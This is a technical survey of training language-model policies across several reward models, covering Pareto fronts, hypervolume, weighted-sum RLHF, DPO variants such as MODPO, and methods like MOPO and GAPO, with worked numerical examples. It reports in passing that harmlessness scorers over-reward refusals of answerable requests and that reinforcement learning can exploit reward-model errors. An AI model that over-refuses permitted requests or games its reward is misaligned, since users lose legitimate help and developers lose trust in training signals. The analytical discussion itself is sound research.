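# Approximating the Pareto Front of Language Model Policies across Several Reward Models

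## Several reward models and the set of best trade-offs

Developers who fine-tune a language model usually score its answers with a reward model, a second network that takes a prompt and a response and returns a number. A developer who cares about several qualities can train a reward model for each, but their scores will conflict on some prompts. Tanwar and Atanasova (2026), in *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*, give an example involving a user's email request. Their harmlessness scorer preferred a refusal, treating the request as a privacy violation, while their helpfulness scorer preferred the response that included the information.

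Neither response is best by both scores, and the same is true of the models that produce them. A developer can choose one compromise and train a model for it, or produce a family of models that spans the best available compromises, known as the Pareto front, and choose among them later. Any such family only approximates the front, because nobody can train every possible model.

### Where the scores come from

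Reward models learn from comparisons. Annotators see a prompt x with two responses and mark the one they prefer, and training pushes the score r of the preferred response above the other. The usual assumption, the Bradley–Terry model, ties the gap between two scores to the probability of the choice:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Equal scores mean that annotators are equally likely to pick either response. A gap of one point means that they pick the higher-scoring response about 73 percent of the time, and a gap of two points means about 88 percent. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) show in *Direct Preference Optimization* that adding a constant to the scores of all responses to a prompt changes neither the predicted choices nor the best policy, so only the gaps matter. A 4 for helpfulness therefore can't be meaningfully equated with a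 4 for harmlessness until someone decides how the two scales relate.

Training separate reward models requires separate comparison data. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, ran two tasks at the AI company Anthropic. In one, crowdworkers asked a model for help and picked the more helpful answer. In the other, they tried to provoke harmful answers and picked the more harmful one. Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, had annotators rank the same pair of responses twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. When the prompt asked how to become a serial killer, the fuller and better structured answer ranked higher for helpfulness, but the refusal ranked higher for harmlessness.

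The conflict is strong in the trained scorers. Tanwar and Atanasova tested theirs on XSTest, a benchmark that mixes requests a model should answer with requests it should refuse. Where the model should answer, the harmlessness scorers ranked the right response first in 6 percent of cases and the helpfulness scorers in 91 percent. Where it should refuse, the harmlessness scorers did so in 99 percent of cases and the helpfulness scorers in 12 percent. Scorers trained on both kinds of data fell in between, at 64 percent on requests to answer and 86 percent on requests to refuse.

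Whether mixing the data does lasting damage is less clear. Tanwar and Atanasova found that mixed scorers often did worse than specialized ones, but they used small SmolLM2 and GPT-2 models. Bai and colleagues, whose models had up to 52 billion parameters, found that larger scorers did better on both kinds of data at once and were less sensitive to the proportions of the mix. Interference within a scorer may well shrink with size, but the criteria will still conflict, because refusing the serial-killer prompt remains less helpful than answering it.

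### Training against a score

A policy is a language model seen as a rule that gives each prompt a probability distribution over responses. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the policy π generates responses, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely. The objective has a second term:

maximize over π: E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

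The expectation E is over prompts and the policy's own responses. π₀ is the reference model, the starting point for fine-tuning. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of log(π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)) over the policy's responses. It is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities and grows as the policy shifts toward responses that the reference model would rarely give. The number β sets how heavily this divergence is penalized. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty: a reward model is accurate only near the kind of text it was trained on, and without the penalty a policy can end up producing only a few high-scoring answers.

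This problem has an exact solution on paper:

π*(y|x) = π₀(y|x) · exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

Z(x) makes the probabilities sum to 1. Suppose a prompt has only two possible responses, equally likely under the reference model, with rewards 1 and 0. The best policy gives the better response 88 percent of the time with β = 0.5, 73 percent with β = 1, and 55 percent with β = 5.

Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced, rearranges this formula to write the reward in terms of the policy. When this expression is substituted into the Bradley–Terry model, Z(x) cancels because the model depends only on differences in reward. The result is a loss that fits the policy directly to the annotators' comparisons, so DPO needs neither a separate reward model nor reinforcement learning.

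With n reward models, the simplest step is linear scalarization, which turns the rewards into one by a weighted sum. The preference weights w = (w₁, …, wₙ) are non-negative, sum to 1 and say how much each reward counts. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond One-Preference-Fits-All Alignment*, who extend DPO to several objectives, state the problem this way:

maximize over π: E[w₁r₁(x, y) + … + wₙrₙ(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

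Each choice of w has its own best policy, so covering many choices can mean storing many large models. Low-rank adapters reduce the storage needed. In *LoRA*, Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021) freeze the original model and add a trainable correction to selected parameter matrices. The correction is the product of two thin matrices. A square matrix with 12,288 rows has about 151 million entries, while a correction of rank 4, whose thin matrices are 4 numbers wide, needs fewer than 100,000. For GPT-3, OpenAI's model with 175 billion parameters, one adapter took 35 megabytes and a full copy took 350 gigabytes, so a hundred adapted versions fit in about 354 gigabytes instead of 35 terabytes. The adapters also cut the memory needed to train GPT-3 from 1.2 terabytes to 350 gigabytes, but they don't reduce the number of training runs.

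### Dominance, the front and hypervolume

Suppose a developer has five policies and has measured the average reward of each over the same prompts. The numbers are invented.

| Policy | Typical behavior | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Weighted sum at w = (0.5, 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Answers everything in full | 8 | 1 | 4.5 |
| B | Answers and adds relevant cautions | 6 | 5 | 5.5 |
| C | Answers in outline only | 4 | 6 | 5.0 |
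| D | Answers with cautions that miss the point | 5 | 4 | 4.5 |
| E | Refuses when in doubt | 1 | 8 | 4.5 |

One policy dominates another when it scores at least as well on every reward and better on at least one. B dominates D because it scores 6 to D's 5 on one reward and 5 to D's 4 on the other. Someone who cares only about these two rewards has no reason to pick D, whatever their priorities. The weighted sum in the last column doesn't show this, because D ties with A and E. Switching between any two of A, B, C and E raises one reward and lowers the other, so these four policies form the Pareto front of the set.

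A front depends on which policies are being compared. Rame, Couairon and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarded soups*, note that the true front is unknown in real applications, since better data or a better algorithm could improve it, and they compare fronts only within one training procedure. The rewards are also averages over prompts, so although B beats D on average, it may still lose to D on particular questions.

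Preference weights select points on the front, but a small change in the weights can cause a large jump between points. In the table, B wins for any weight on helpfulness between 3/8 and 2/3. Just above 2/3, A wins instead, and harmlessness falls from 5 to 1. C does not win under any weights, although nothing dominates it, so a weighted sum can miss part of a front.

Comparing two whole families of policies takes a single number, and the common choice is hypervolume. It is the area of reward space that a set of policies dominates, or the volume when there are more than two rewards, counted from a fixed reference point. Guerreiro, Fonseca and Paquete (2020), in *The Hypervolume Indicator*, describe it as a union of boxes. With (0, 0) as the reference point, each policy in the table contributes the rectangle between (0, 0) and its own rewards, and overlaps count once. The sum is easiest in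 vertical strips along the helpfulness axis:

- from 0 to 1 the tallest rectangle is E's, so the strip has area 1 × 8 = 8
- from 1 to 4 it is C's: 3 × 6 = 18
- from 4 to 6 it is B's: 2 × 5 = 10
- from 6 to 8 only A's is left: 2 × 1 = 2

The hypervolume is 38. D adds nothing, because its rectangle lies inside B's. Without C the hypervolume would be 35, so C adds 3 even though no weighted sum selects it. According to Guerreiro and colleagues, only hypervolume-based measures always give a strictly higher value to a set of policies that dominates another.

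A weakness of this measure is that the total depends on the reference point. Moving the point to (1, 1) lowers the total to 23, and A and E then contribute nothing because each has a reward of exactly 1. *On Scalability of Multi-Objective Evolutionary Algorithms on Combinatorial Optimisation Problems* (2026) warns of this sensitivity and, for each reward, sets the point below the front's worst value by a tenth of the front's range, which here gives (0.3, 0.3). Rame and colleagues instead measure the area between the front and an ideal point, so lower is better in their results.

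### Why keep a family of policies

Averaging the rewards and training once takes less compute, and it is enough if someone knows the right weights in advance. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (2014) distinguishes that case from two others. The weights may become known only after training, or a person may never state any and instead look over the options and pick one. Both cases call for a set of policies. An assistant with many kinds of users seems closer to them than to the first case.

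Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues (2021), in *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, argue against fixing one reward before training. A designer who does this sets the weights, trains, looks at the behavior and adjusts the weights until the result is acceptable. This process tries only a few trade-offs, with little guidance, and can stop far from the best one. Weights are also hard to choose because doubling the weight on an objective need not double what one gets of it. (The jump from B to A above is an extreme case.) The engineer also ends up making a decision that belongs to someone else. In one of their examples, a reservoir operator has to balance irrigation against flooding, which is properly a matter for a government. People also change their minds, and a single policy then needs retraining. Rame and colleagues make the same complaint about language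 models, arguing that settling a trade-off before training shifts responsibility to the engineers and gives users no say.

Lee, Cho and Park (2026), in *Which Preferences to Train On?*, give an example of choosing the trade-off after training. They trained a policy that accepts preference weights and asked it which animals one can hunt for fun. With all the weight on helpfulness, it listed game including deer, ducks, geese, elk, moose and bear. With equal weights, it gave a similar list and advised checking local laws and licenses. With all the weight on harmlessness, it refused. An outdoor shop and a primary school could reasonably want different weights, and neither would need a new training run.

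A developer can also handle conflicting rewards without a family of policies. Dai and colleagues maximize helpfulness subject to a limit on expected harm, and their algorithm adjusts the weight on harm during training until the policy respects the limit. This suits a developer who can say how much harm is too much, although the limit is then as fixed as any weights would be. Besides the computation it requires, a family has the drawback of making extreme policies available. Rame and colleagues cite the worry that personalized models could reinforce their users' biases, and favor personalization within bounds.

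### Rewards for qualities and rewards for people

A reward can measure a quality of the response, such as helpfulness or brevity, or how well the response suits a particular person or group. The same mathematical definitions apply in both cases. When the rewards measure qualities, w describes one chooser's priorities, but when they measure how well a response suits different people, w sets how much each person's satisfaction counts, which is a question of fairness. One policy then dominates another if it leaves nobody worse off and at least one person better off.

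Choosing the scale of each reward model is harder when the models represent groups of people instead of qualities. In the Bradley–Terry model, the size of the gaps between rewards reflects how consistently annotators choose. A group whose members often disagree with one another will therefore get a reward model with small gaps, and at equal preference weights it will influence the policy less than a group of the same size whose members agree. Someone trading off two qualities can rescale them until the results look right to them, but rescaling two groups' reward models amounts to deciding whose preferences are stronger.

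Most experiments use reward models that score qualities of an answer rather than the preferences of different groups of people. *Beyond Compromise* (2026) trains on harmlessness, helpfulness and humor. *Preference Orchestrator* (2025) uses those three for one task and instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness for another. Zhou and colleagues motivate their method with groups that hold different values, but test it on helpfulness against harmlessness and on annotators' preferences against relevance, factuality and completeness. Rame and colleagues also start from the diversity of human opinion, but several of their language experiments combine reward models that all judge whether an answer is adequate and differ only in how their makers built them. They come closest to representing different people in image generation, where two scorers reflect different aesthetic tastes.

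The gap affects how to read the evidence, because the shape of a front depends on how the rewards relate. Helpfulness and harmlessness conflict strongly on dangerous requests. Lee and colleagues used two summary scorers, one for stating the main point briefly and one for adding nothing false, which were nearly independent and so left little trade-off to trace. Two groups of people might agree about almost everything but disagree sharply on a few subjects, and results on qualities don't establish how well a method would handle that case. Quality scores can also reflect differences between people. Bai and colleagues let their crowdworkers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" as they saw fit, and the resulting scorer blends those interpretations into one.

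### What the methods train

The methods for producing a family of policies differ most in how many models they train. Multi-objective RLHF and the multi-objective version of DPO both train one model per weighting. This optimizes each policy separately, but the number of training runs grows quickly with the number of rewards. Weights in steps of 0.1 give 11 combinations for two rewards, 66 for three and 286 for four.

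A second approach trains one model per reward, called an expert, and combines the experts afterwards to produce the intermediate policies. Rewarded soups, the method of Rame and colleagues, averages the experts' parameters, so any mixture is a single model the same size as one expert. Other methods mix the experts' next-token predictions, which requires running every expert to generate each token. Some methods train each expert on a fixed blend of rewards instead of a single one. In all of these methods, the number of training runs grows with the number of rewards rather than the number of weightings, but the intermediate policies are not trained directly, so their quality depends on how well the experts combine.

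The remaining methods train a single model, a conditioned policy that takes the preference weights as an input. The weights can be written into the prompt, as in the policy that answered the hunting question, whose instructions take the form "Be 80% harmless, 20% helpful". They can also change some of the model's parameters directly. Either way, a new trade-off requires only a new input, provided the model has learned to behave well across the whole range of weights.

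## Which trade-offs a weighted sum of rewards can reach

Multi-objective RLHF is the most direct way to produce a family of policies. A developer chooses preference weights w, say 0.3 for helpfulness and 0.7 for harmlessness, and runs RLHF from the reference model on the weighted sum of rewards minus the KL penalty. The developer repeats this for each w on a grid and saves each resulting policy. The average rewards of the saved policies trace an approximate front. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Gradient-Adaptive Policy Optimization*, warn that training on a weighted sum of conflicting rewards is often even less stable than ordinary RLHF.

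A weighted sum of rewards is itself a reward, so the formula for the best policy under one reward carries over:

π_w(y|x) = π₀(y|x) · exp((w₁r₁(x, y) + … + wₙrₙ(x, y)) / β) / Z_w(x)

Suppose the reference model is equally likely to produce two responses, and one is 2 points more helpful but 1 point less harmless. With equal weights, its weighted reward is 0.5 higher, and at β = 0.5 the policy π_w is about 2.7 times as likely to produce it as the other. With one third of the weight on helpfulness and two thirds on harmlessness, the weighted rewards are equal, and π_w is equally likely to produce either response. In practice, training only approximates π_w. Multi-objective DPO trains toward the same policy without reinforcement learning.

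### What a maximizer guarantees

Without the KL penalty, the objective is a weighted sum w₁J₁(π) + … + wₙJₙ(π), where Jᵢ(π) is policy π's average score on reward i. If π maximizes this sum and every weight is positive, no other policy dominates π. A dominating policy would score at least as well on every reward and better on at least one, so its weighted sum would be higher than the maximum, which is a contradiction. *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* (2024) proves this for multi-objective reinforcement learning in general. The argument above holds for any set of policies, including those a small network can represent, but it requires training to find the true maximum.

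The argument fails if a reward has zero weight. If all the weight is on helpfulness, two equally helpful policies tie even if one is far more harmful, and training may return either. Lee and colleagues describe such solutions as only weakly Pareto-optimal, meaning that no policy beats them on every reward, but another may be less harmful and equally helpful. Giving harmlessness a small positive weight avoids the problem.

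With the KL penalty, π_w gives up some reward to stay near the reference model, so policies that move further away can dominate it. No policy that stays at least as close can dominate π_w, because that policy would then have a higher penalized total. In theory, this also holds when some weights are zero, because the penalized problem has exactly one solution, so no other policy can tie with π_w.

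### Points that no weighting selects

A prompt might have three possible responses that score (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.4, 0.4) on two rewards. None of them dominates another. If the weights sum to 1, the third response always has a weighted score of 0.4, while one of the other two always scores at least 0.5 because the larger weight is at least 0.5. Among these three, the third response is therefore an unsupported point, meaning that it lies on the Pareto front but no choice of weights makes it the best.

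However, a policy can mix responses. If it gives the first and second responses half the time each, its average rewards are (0.5, 0.5), which dominate the compromise's (0.4, 0.4). The compromise is therefore not on the Pareto front when mixtures are allowed, and a weighted sum loses nothing by not selecting it.

The same reasoning works for any rewards. A policy's average reward is the sum of the responses' scores multiplied by their probabilities, so it is linear in those probabilities. Following one policy with probability α and another the rest of the time gives α times the first policy's rewards plus 1 − α times the second's. The set of achievable rewards therefore contains the straight line between any two of its points, so it is convex. At any point on the front of a convex set, one can draw a line (or a plane, with three rewards) that touches the set there and has the whole set on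 one side. Its slope gives non-negative weights for which that point maximizes the weighted sum. Every point of the front is therefore supported when all stochastic policies are allowed. Policy C in the earlier table was unsupported only because the table had five policies. Sending 60 percent of requests to B and 40 percent to E would average 4 for helpfulness and 6.2 for harmlessness, which beats C's 4 and 6.

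A supported point can be hard to reach with a weighted sum. At equal weights, every mixture of the first two responses ties, and any other weighting selects only one of them. The KL penalty breaks the tie. With a uniform reference model, β = 0.1 and equal weights, the three responses have weighted rewards of 0.5, 0.5 and 0.4 and probabilities of about 0.42, 0.42 and 0.16. This policy's average rewards are about (0.48, 0.48), slightly worse than those of the even mix, but its KL divergence from the reference model is 0.08 instead of 0.41.

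The convexity argument may not fully carry over to a trained network. It covers every distribution over responses, but one network with limited parameters may be unable to represent a mixture of two others. Its front could then have dents that no weighting reaches. A developer can fill a dent by storing the two models and picking one at random for each request. Lu, Herman and Yu (2023), in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, remark that researchers had recently paid little attention to basic properties, such as convexity, of the spaces their algorithms search.

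Lu, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting* that no fixed weighting can find the best trade-offs, because average rewards depend on a network's parameters in a highly non-convex way. This seems to confuse non-convexity in the parameters with non-convexity in the set of achievable rewards. The first can leave training stuck at a poor policy, even with a single reward, but it doesn't imply the second.

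A stronger objection is that average rewards don't show whether each answer is balanced. Someone who asks for balance may want every answer to be balanced, but the even mix always gives a one-sided answer. A developer who cares about this has to change the reward, for instance by giving each response the lower of its two scores. The compromise then gets 0.4 and the other two responses get 0.

### Uneven spacing

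Equal steps in the weights rarely give equal steps along the front, and the three-response example shows why. Each column below gives the exact solution π_w for one weighting. The results for weights below 0.5 mirror those shown.

| Weight on the first reward | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First reward, β = 0.1 | 0.48 | 0.83 | 0.95 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Second reward, β = 0.1 | 0.48 | 0.15 | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
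| First reward, β = 1 | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.60 | 0.64 |

At β = 0.1, raising the weight from 0.5 to 0.6 increases the first reward by 0.35, but raising it from 0.9 to 1 adds only 0.003. The formula for π_w divides the gap between two responses' weighted totals by β and then takes the exponential. Once the gap is several times β, one response has nearly all the probability, and adding weight changes little. At β = 1, the steps are nearly equal, but the whole grid of weights from 0 to 1 moves the first reward only between 0.31 and 0.64. Lowering β therefore lengthens the front but crowds most of the policies at its ends.

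The scales of the rewards also matter. If the first reward model gave scores ten times as large, policies would start to favor the first response once that model's weight passed 1/11, so ten of the eleven policies on a grid in steps of 0.1 would favor it. Adding weights where neighboring policies lie far apart helps, but each added weight requires another training run.

Uneven coverage also appears in experiments. Rewards-in-Context is a method that writes target scores into the prompt. In *ParetoHqD*, Gu, Wang and colleagues (2025) ran it on a summarization task at eleven evenly spaced weightings and got a poorly distributed front. They attribute this to the method's rule for converting weights into targets. With two rewards, any weight above one half sets that reward's target to its maximum, so only the other target still varies.

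### A floor on one reward

A developer may find it easier to say how harmless a policy must be than to choose a weight. Agnihotri, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Objective Preference Optimization*, ask what "0.6 helpful, 0.4 safe" would even imply. Their method, MOPO, maximizes one criterion and puts a floor under each of the others:

maximize over π: P₁(π) − τ · KL(π ‖ π₀), subject to P₂(π) ≥ b

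P₁ and P₂ are the probabilities that annotators prefer the policy's response to a comparison response when judging by each criterion, so the method needs no reward models. The number τ plays the role of β, and b is the floor.

The solution's probabilities are proportional to π₀(y) · exp((p₁(y) + μp₂(y)) / τ), where p₁ and p₂ are the preference probabilities for a single response. The algorithm raises the multiplier μ when the policy is below the floor and lowers it when the policy is above the floor. So μ acts as the ratio of two preference weights, but the algorithm sets it instead of the developer. Over all stochastic policies, a weighted sum of the same quantities can therefore reach every point that a floor can. The advantage of a floor is control over the second criterion, since evenly spaced floors give evenly spaced values of it wherever the floor binds.

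Agnihotri and colleagues go further and claim that methods based on a combined reward fail to recover the front. They tested this on synthetic problems with a known front, where inputs x and outputs y are numbers between 0 and 1 and two formulas supply the rewards. They trained policies with DPO on four data sets: preferences by the first reward, preferences by the second, only the pairs on which both rewards agree, and preferences by a weighted sum. All four policies missed large parts of the front. MOPO came close to it, as did choosing the output with the highest first reward among those whose second reward met a set minimum. The paper shows these results in plots and doesn't report measured distances to the front.

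The formulas suggest a narrower reading. In one problem, the rewards are √y − y and −y², plus terms that depend only on x. Both are concave in y, so varying the weights reaches every trade-off at a given x, and a policy trained on one weighting misses the rest only because it is a single policy. In the other problem, the rewards are (x + y)² and log((1 + x)/(1 + y)). Both are convex in y, so maximizing a weighted sum always picks y = 0 or y = 1, and only a floor selects anything in between. But as in the three-response example, mixing the two extremes does better than choosing an output between them. At x = 0.5, a coin flip between the extremes averages 1.25 on the first reward and 0.06 on the second, while the single output that scores 1.25 on the first scores −0.08 on the second.

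On real data, MOPO modifies the idealized problem. It applies the floor to a pessimistic estimate, because finite data can make a policy appear to meet the floor when it doesn't. It also periodically resets the floor to a fraction of what a recent policy achieved, and replaces the reference model with a recent policy. These changes help when nobody knows a sensible floor in advance, but they weaken the guarantee of a fixed minimum.

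MOPO did better than PARM in some language-model experiments but not all. Agnihotri and colleagues used MOPO to tune Zephyr-7b-beta for helpfulness and harmlessness, and report normalized rewards of 0.53 and 0.51, against 0.35 and 0.33 for multi-objective DPO. PARM, which guides generation with a single reward model that accepts preference weights, scored 0.45 and 0.48. On a Mistral model, PARM scored higher than MOPO on helpfulness, 0.48 to 0.45, and both scored 0.47 on harmlessness. With humor as a third reward, MOPO was more helpful and funnier than PARM but less harmless, so neither method dominated the other.

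### Weights that change during training

A model learns some rewards faster than others, and training with fixed weights keeps optimizing for a reward that has stopped improving. Lu, Wang and colleagues propose two remedies.

One method keeps the weights a person chose and multiplies the combined reward by 0.5 + 1.5 · tanh(ΔHV), where ΔHV is the hypervolume that the latest checkpoint adds to the front found so far. The factor is 0.5 when a checkpoint adds nothing and approaches 2 as the added hypervolume grows. Because the factor scales all the rewards equally, it changes how strongly the policy learns but not the intended trade-off.

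The other remedy works without stated preferences. It computes each reward's gradient, the direction in parameter space that raises that reward fastest, and takes the inner product of that gradient with the sum of all the gradients. The inner product is high if the reward's own gradient is large or if improving that reward also improves the others. The method then multiplies each reward's weight by an exponential of its inner product and rescales the weights to sum to 1.

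Lu and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics problems with rewards for accuracy, conciseness and clarity, and compared both methods with three fixed weightings. They report averages over the undominated checkpoints of a run. With the training algorithm GRPO, the gradient method reached 83.6 percent accuracy with 650 tokens per answer and a clarity score of 0.98. The most accurate fixed weighting matched that accuracy but used 831 tokens and scored 0.948 for clarity. With REINFORCE, the gradient method did better on all three measures, with 80.2 percent accuracy against 76.4 for the best fixed weighting. With RLOO, it gave shorter and clearer answers but was a percentage point less accurate than the best fixed weighting. The gradient method also needed about six fewer training steps on average, out of roughly seventy.

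The hypervolume method was less consistent. Under GRPO, when the weights favored accuracy, it improved all three measures, raising accuracy from 83.2 to 85.0 percent, cutting length from 701 to 619 tokens, and slightly improving clarity. With equal weights, accuracy fell from 83.2 to 82.5 percent.

These results are evidence that changing the weights during training can make it more efficient, but only weak evidence that doing so reaches trade-offs that no fixed weighting can reach. The gradient method soon cut the weight on conciseness to about 0.2, while the lowest value among the fixed weightings was 0.25, so no fixed weighting was tested at the weights the method settled on. The method also sets the trade-off automatically, which suits a developer who wants one good model better than one who wants a family of models with different trade-offs.

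### Balancing gradients

Gradients can also replace the weighted sum. The multiple-gradient descent algorithm (MGDA) computes the shortest vector among all weighted averages of the rewards' gradients. Unless that vector is zero, a small step along it improves every reward. When it is zero, no direction improves all of them, and the policy is Pareto stationary. This condition is necessary for Pareto optimality but not sufficient.

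MGDA raises all rewards at the same rate, even if one has nearly peaked and another has far to go. GAPO, the method of Li and colleagues, instead divides each gradient by its length raised to a power p before finding their shortest weighted average. Suppose two gradients are perpendicular, with lengths 1 and 3. MGDA improves both rewards equally. GAPO improves the second reward 3 times as fast as the first with p = 1 and 9 times as fast with p = 2, so the reward with more room to improve rises faster. Computing full gradients for every reward takes a lot of memory, so Li and colleagues use only the gradients of the network's last layer.

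They tested GAPO on Mistral-7B with two data sets. The scores below are average rewards, helpfulness first and harmlessness second.

| Method | PKU-SafeRLHF | HH-RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness reward only | 9.52, −11.77 | 9.44, −5.02 |
| Harmlessness reward only | −7.21, 13.05 | −2.53, 13.07 |
| Safe RLHF (limit on harm) | 5.02, 1.83 | 7.62, 5.70 |
| MGDA | 7.34, 5.94 | 10.90, 8.22 |
| GAPO, p = 1 | 7.48, 7.92 | 12.56, 9.82 |
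| GAPO, p = 2 | 7.67, 6.81 | 12.87, 9.58 |

GAPO dominates both MGDA and Safe RLHF on each data set. On HH-RLHF, GAPO's policy is even more helpful than the policy trained only for helpfulness. A policy that truly maximized helpfulness would be at least as helpful as GAPO's, so either its training fell short of the maximum or GAPO moved further from the reference model. In either case, how well a run optimizes can matter more than which points a weighted sum could reach in theory.

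To produce a family of policies, Li and colleagues add a variant, P-GAPO, which scales every gradient to length 1 and then adds the gradients up with preference weights. Multiplying a reward by ten therefore no longer changes the update, which removes one source of uneven spacing. With two rewards, however, the gradients point in opposite directions in the interior of the front, so after scaling they cancel only if the weights are equal. With unequal weights, the policy should in theory keep drifting toward the reward with the larger weight, and the final trade-off will depend partly on when training stops.

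### Training on data near the front

ParetoHqD applies the idea of a front to training examples instead of policies. Gu and colleagues score the responses in an existing data set and keep the undominated ones, adding layers of the next-best responses until they have enough. For each choice of preference weights, they draw a ray from an ideal point that combines the highest score in the data on each reward, with the weights setting the ray's direction. The 100 examples nearest the ray become the training set for ordinary supervised fine-tuning. Because training on so few examples risks overfitting, they add a second stage in which some of the tuned models write new responses to 10,000 prompts from the same data set, and they train on the 50 best-matching responses.

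On helpfulness and harmlessness with Llama-2 7B, ParetoHqD reached a hypervolume of 0.75, against 0.38 for multi-objective RLHF, and used far less computation. The comparison somewhat favors ParetoHqD because Gu and colleagues gave it eleven weightings and multi-objective RLHF, which takes more computation, only five. Extra policies can raise hypervolume but never lower it. More importantly, the multi-objective RLHF baseline provides little evidence about what weighted sums can reach, because 35 percent of its responses had collapsed into repetition or fragments of fewer than five words, compared with 19 percent for the untuned model and 7 percent for ParetoHqD.

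Training on a few high-scoring examples seems to account for nearly all of the reduction in collapse that Gu and colleagues report. In their control experiment, they picked the same small number of examples by weighted score instead of by distance to a ray. The collapse rate after the first stage was 6.7 percent, against 6.1 percent with rays. This suggests a different cause from the one they propose, since they attribute the collapse to weighted sums, which they think cause a model to learn conflicting patterns.

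The choice between rays and weighted scores made a clearer difference to coverage. Gu and colleagues built a data set whose front has a dent, and selection by rays took examples from the dented region while selection by weighted score took none. The convexity argument doesn't apply here because the procedure picks individual responses, not mixtures of them. The weighted score leaves out compromises like the (0.4, 0.4) response, which a developer would want in the training data if every answer has to be balanced.

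## Multi-objective direct preference optimization

In 2023, Zhou and colleagues proposed multi-objective direct preference optimization (MODPO), which trains toward the same policy π_w as multi-objective RLHF but uses a classification loss, much as DPO does for a single reward. It uses preference comparisons on one criterion, k, and reward models for the others.

### Deriving the loss

Solved for the rewards, the formula for π_w reads:

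w₁r₁(x, y) + … + wₙrₙ(x, y) = β · log(π_w(y|x) / π₀(y|x)) + β · log Z_w(x)

Z_w(x) is a sum over every possible response, which nobody can compute, but as in DPO, subtracting the equation for one response from the equation for another removes it. Write Δrᵢ for the gap rᵢ(x, y₁) − rᵢ(x, y₂), and D for the difference in log-probability ratio:

D = log(π_w(y₁|x) / π₀(y₁|x)) − log(π_w(y₂|x) / π₀(y₂|x))

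The subtraction leaves:

w₁Δr₁ + … + wₙΔrₙ = β · D

D measures how far training has shifted the odds between the two responses. At D = 0 the odds are those of the reference model, and each added point multiplies the odds of y₁ over y₂ by about 2.7. Solving for the gap on criterion k gives:

Δr_k = (β / w_k) · D − (1 / w_k) · Σ wᵢΔrᵢ, summing over every i except k

Under the Bradley–Terry model, annotators who judge by criterion k prefer y₁ with probability σ(Δr_k). Putting the right-hand side in place of Δr_k, and letting y₁ stand for the response they preferred, produces the MODPO loss:

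loss = −E[log σ((β / w_k) · D − (1 / w_k) · Σ wᵢΔrᵢ)]

During training, D uses the current policy in place of π_w. The second term, the margin, comes from reward models that stay fixed, so the same models can be used for every weighting. Implementing the loss adds two lines of code to DPO. When w_k = 1, the margin is zero and the loss reduces to the DPO loss. The formula divides by zero at w_k = 0, but in their safety experiments Zhou and colleagues already had the policy for this weighting, because their margin reward model was itself a language model trained by DPO on the other criterion.

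The method also works if no criterion has comparison data. Zhou and colleagues label pairs of responses at random and put all the real rewards in the margin. The random labels amount to a dummy criterion with a gap of zero on every pair.

### An example with two rewards

Suppose β = 0.1, and the first answer scores 1 higher than the second on reward k and 2 lower on the other reward.

With w_k = 0.8, the weighted gap is 0.8 · 1 − 0.2 · 2 = 0.4, so the target for D is 0.4 / 0.1 = +4. This multiplies the reference model's odds of the first answer over the second by about 55. With w_k = 0.2, the gap is 0.2 · 1 − 0.8 · 2 = −1.4 and the target is −14, which multiplies the odds of the second answer over the first by about 1.2 million. Training favors the first answer when w_k is above 2/3 and the second when it is below.

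Both cases use the same comparison data. At either target, the quantity inside σ equals 1, so the loss predicts that 73 percent of annotators judging by criterion k pick the first answer. The margin accounts for the difference between these annotators' choices and what the policy should do.

The target of −14 depends on the 27 percent of choices that favor the second answer. If the data set records a single annotator who preferred the first answer, the loss always falls as D rises, so the pair pushes the policy away from −14. The push is tiny at the start of training, because the quantity inside σ is already 8. The policy moves toward −14 only if the data set contains enough dissenting choices, on this pair or on others that the network treats alike.

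### What the equivalence assumes

Zhou and colleagues prove that the minimum of their loss is π_w, the policy that multi-objective RLHF also aims for. The result assumes that the margin reward models are exact and that annotators choose as the Bradley–Terry model predicts. It also assumes that the network can represent π_w, that there are enough comparisons to determine it, and that training finds the minimum.

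Real training violates all of these assumptions, and the two methods fail in different ways. Reinforcement learning scores the policy's own responses, so it can correct bad behavior as it appears, but it can also exploit errors in the reward models. MODPO trains only on a fixed set of responses, so it has no way to correct the policy if it starts to generate text unlike them.

This may partly explain a problem that Tsoi and Dönmez (2026), in *Which Objectives Need a Dial?*, found when they trained MODPO models on seven pairs of objectives. Nearly all the models wrote longer and more repetitive responses than the reference model, in the worst cases about 970 words long. Part of the cause was greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely next token. When they regenerated the responses with a repetition penalty, average length fell by about half.

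### Adding up the losses instead

A simpler approach computes an ordinary DPO loss for each criterion and minimizes the weighted sum. It needs no reward models, but it aims at a different policy. If annotators judging by the two criteria prefer the first answer with probabilities P₁ and P₂, the sum is lowest when

σ(β · D) = w₁P₁ + w₂P₂

Loss weighting therefore averages probabilities, whereas MODPO averages rewards. In the example, the probabilities are 73 and 12 percent, and the targets for D become +4.4 and −11.4 instead of +4 and −14.

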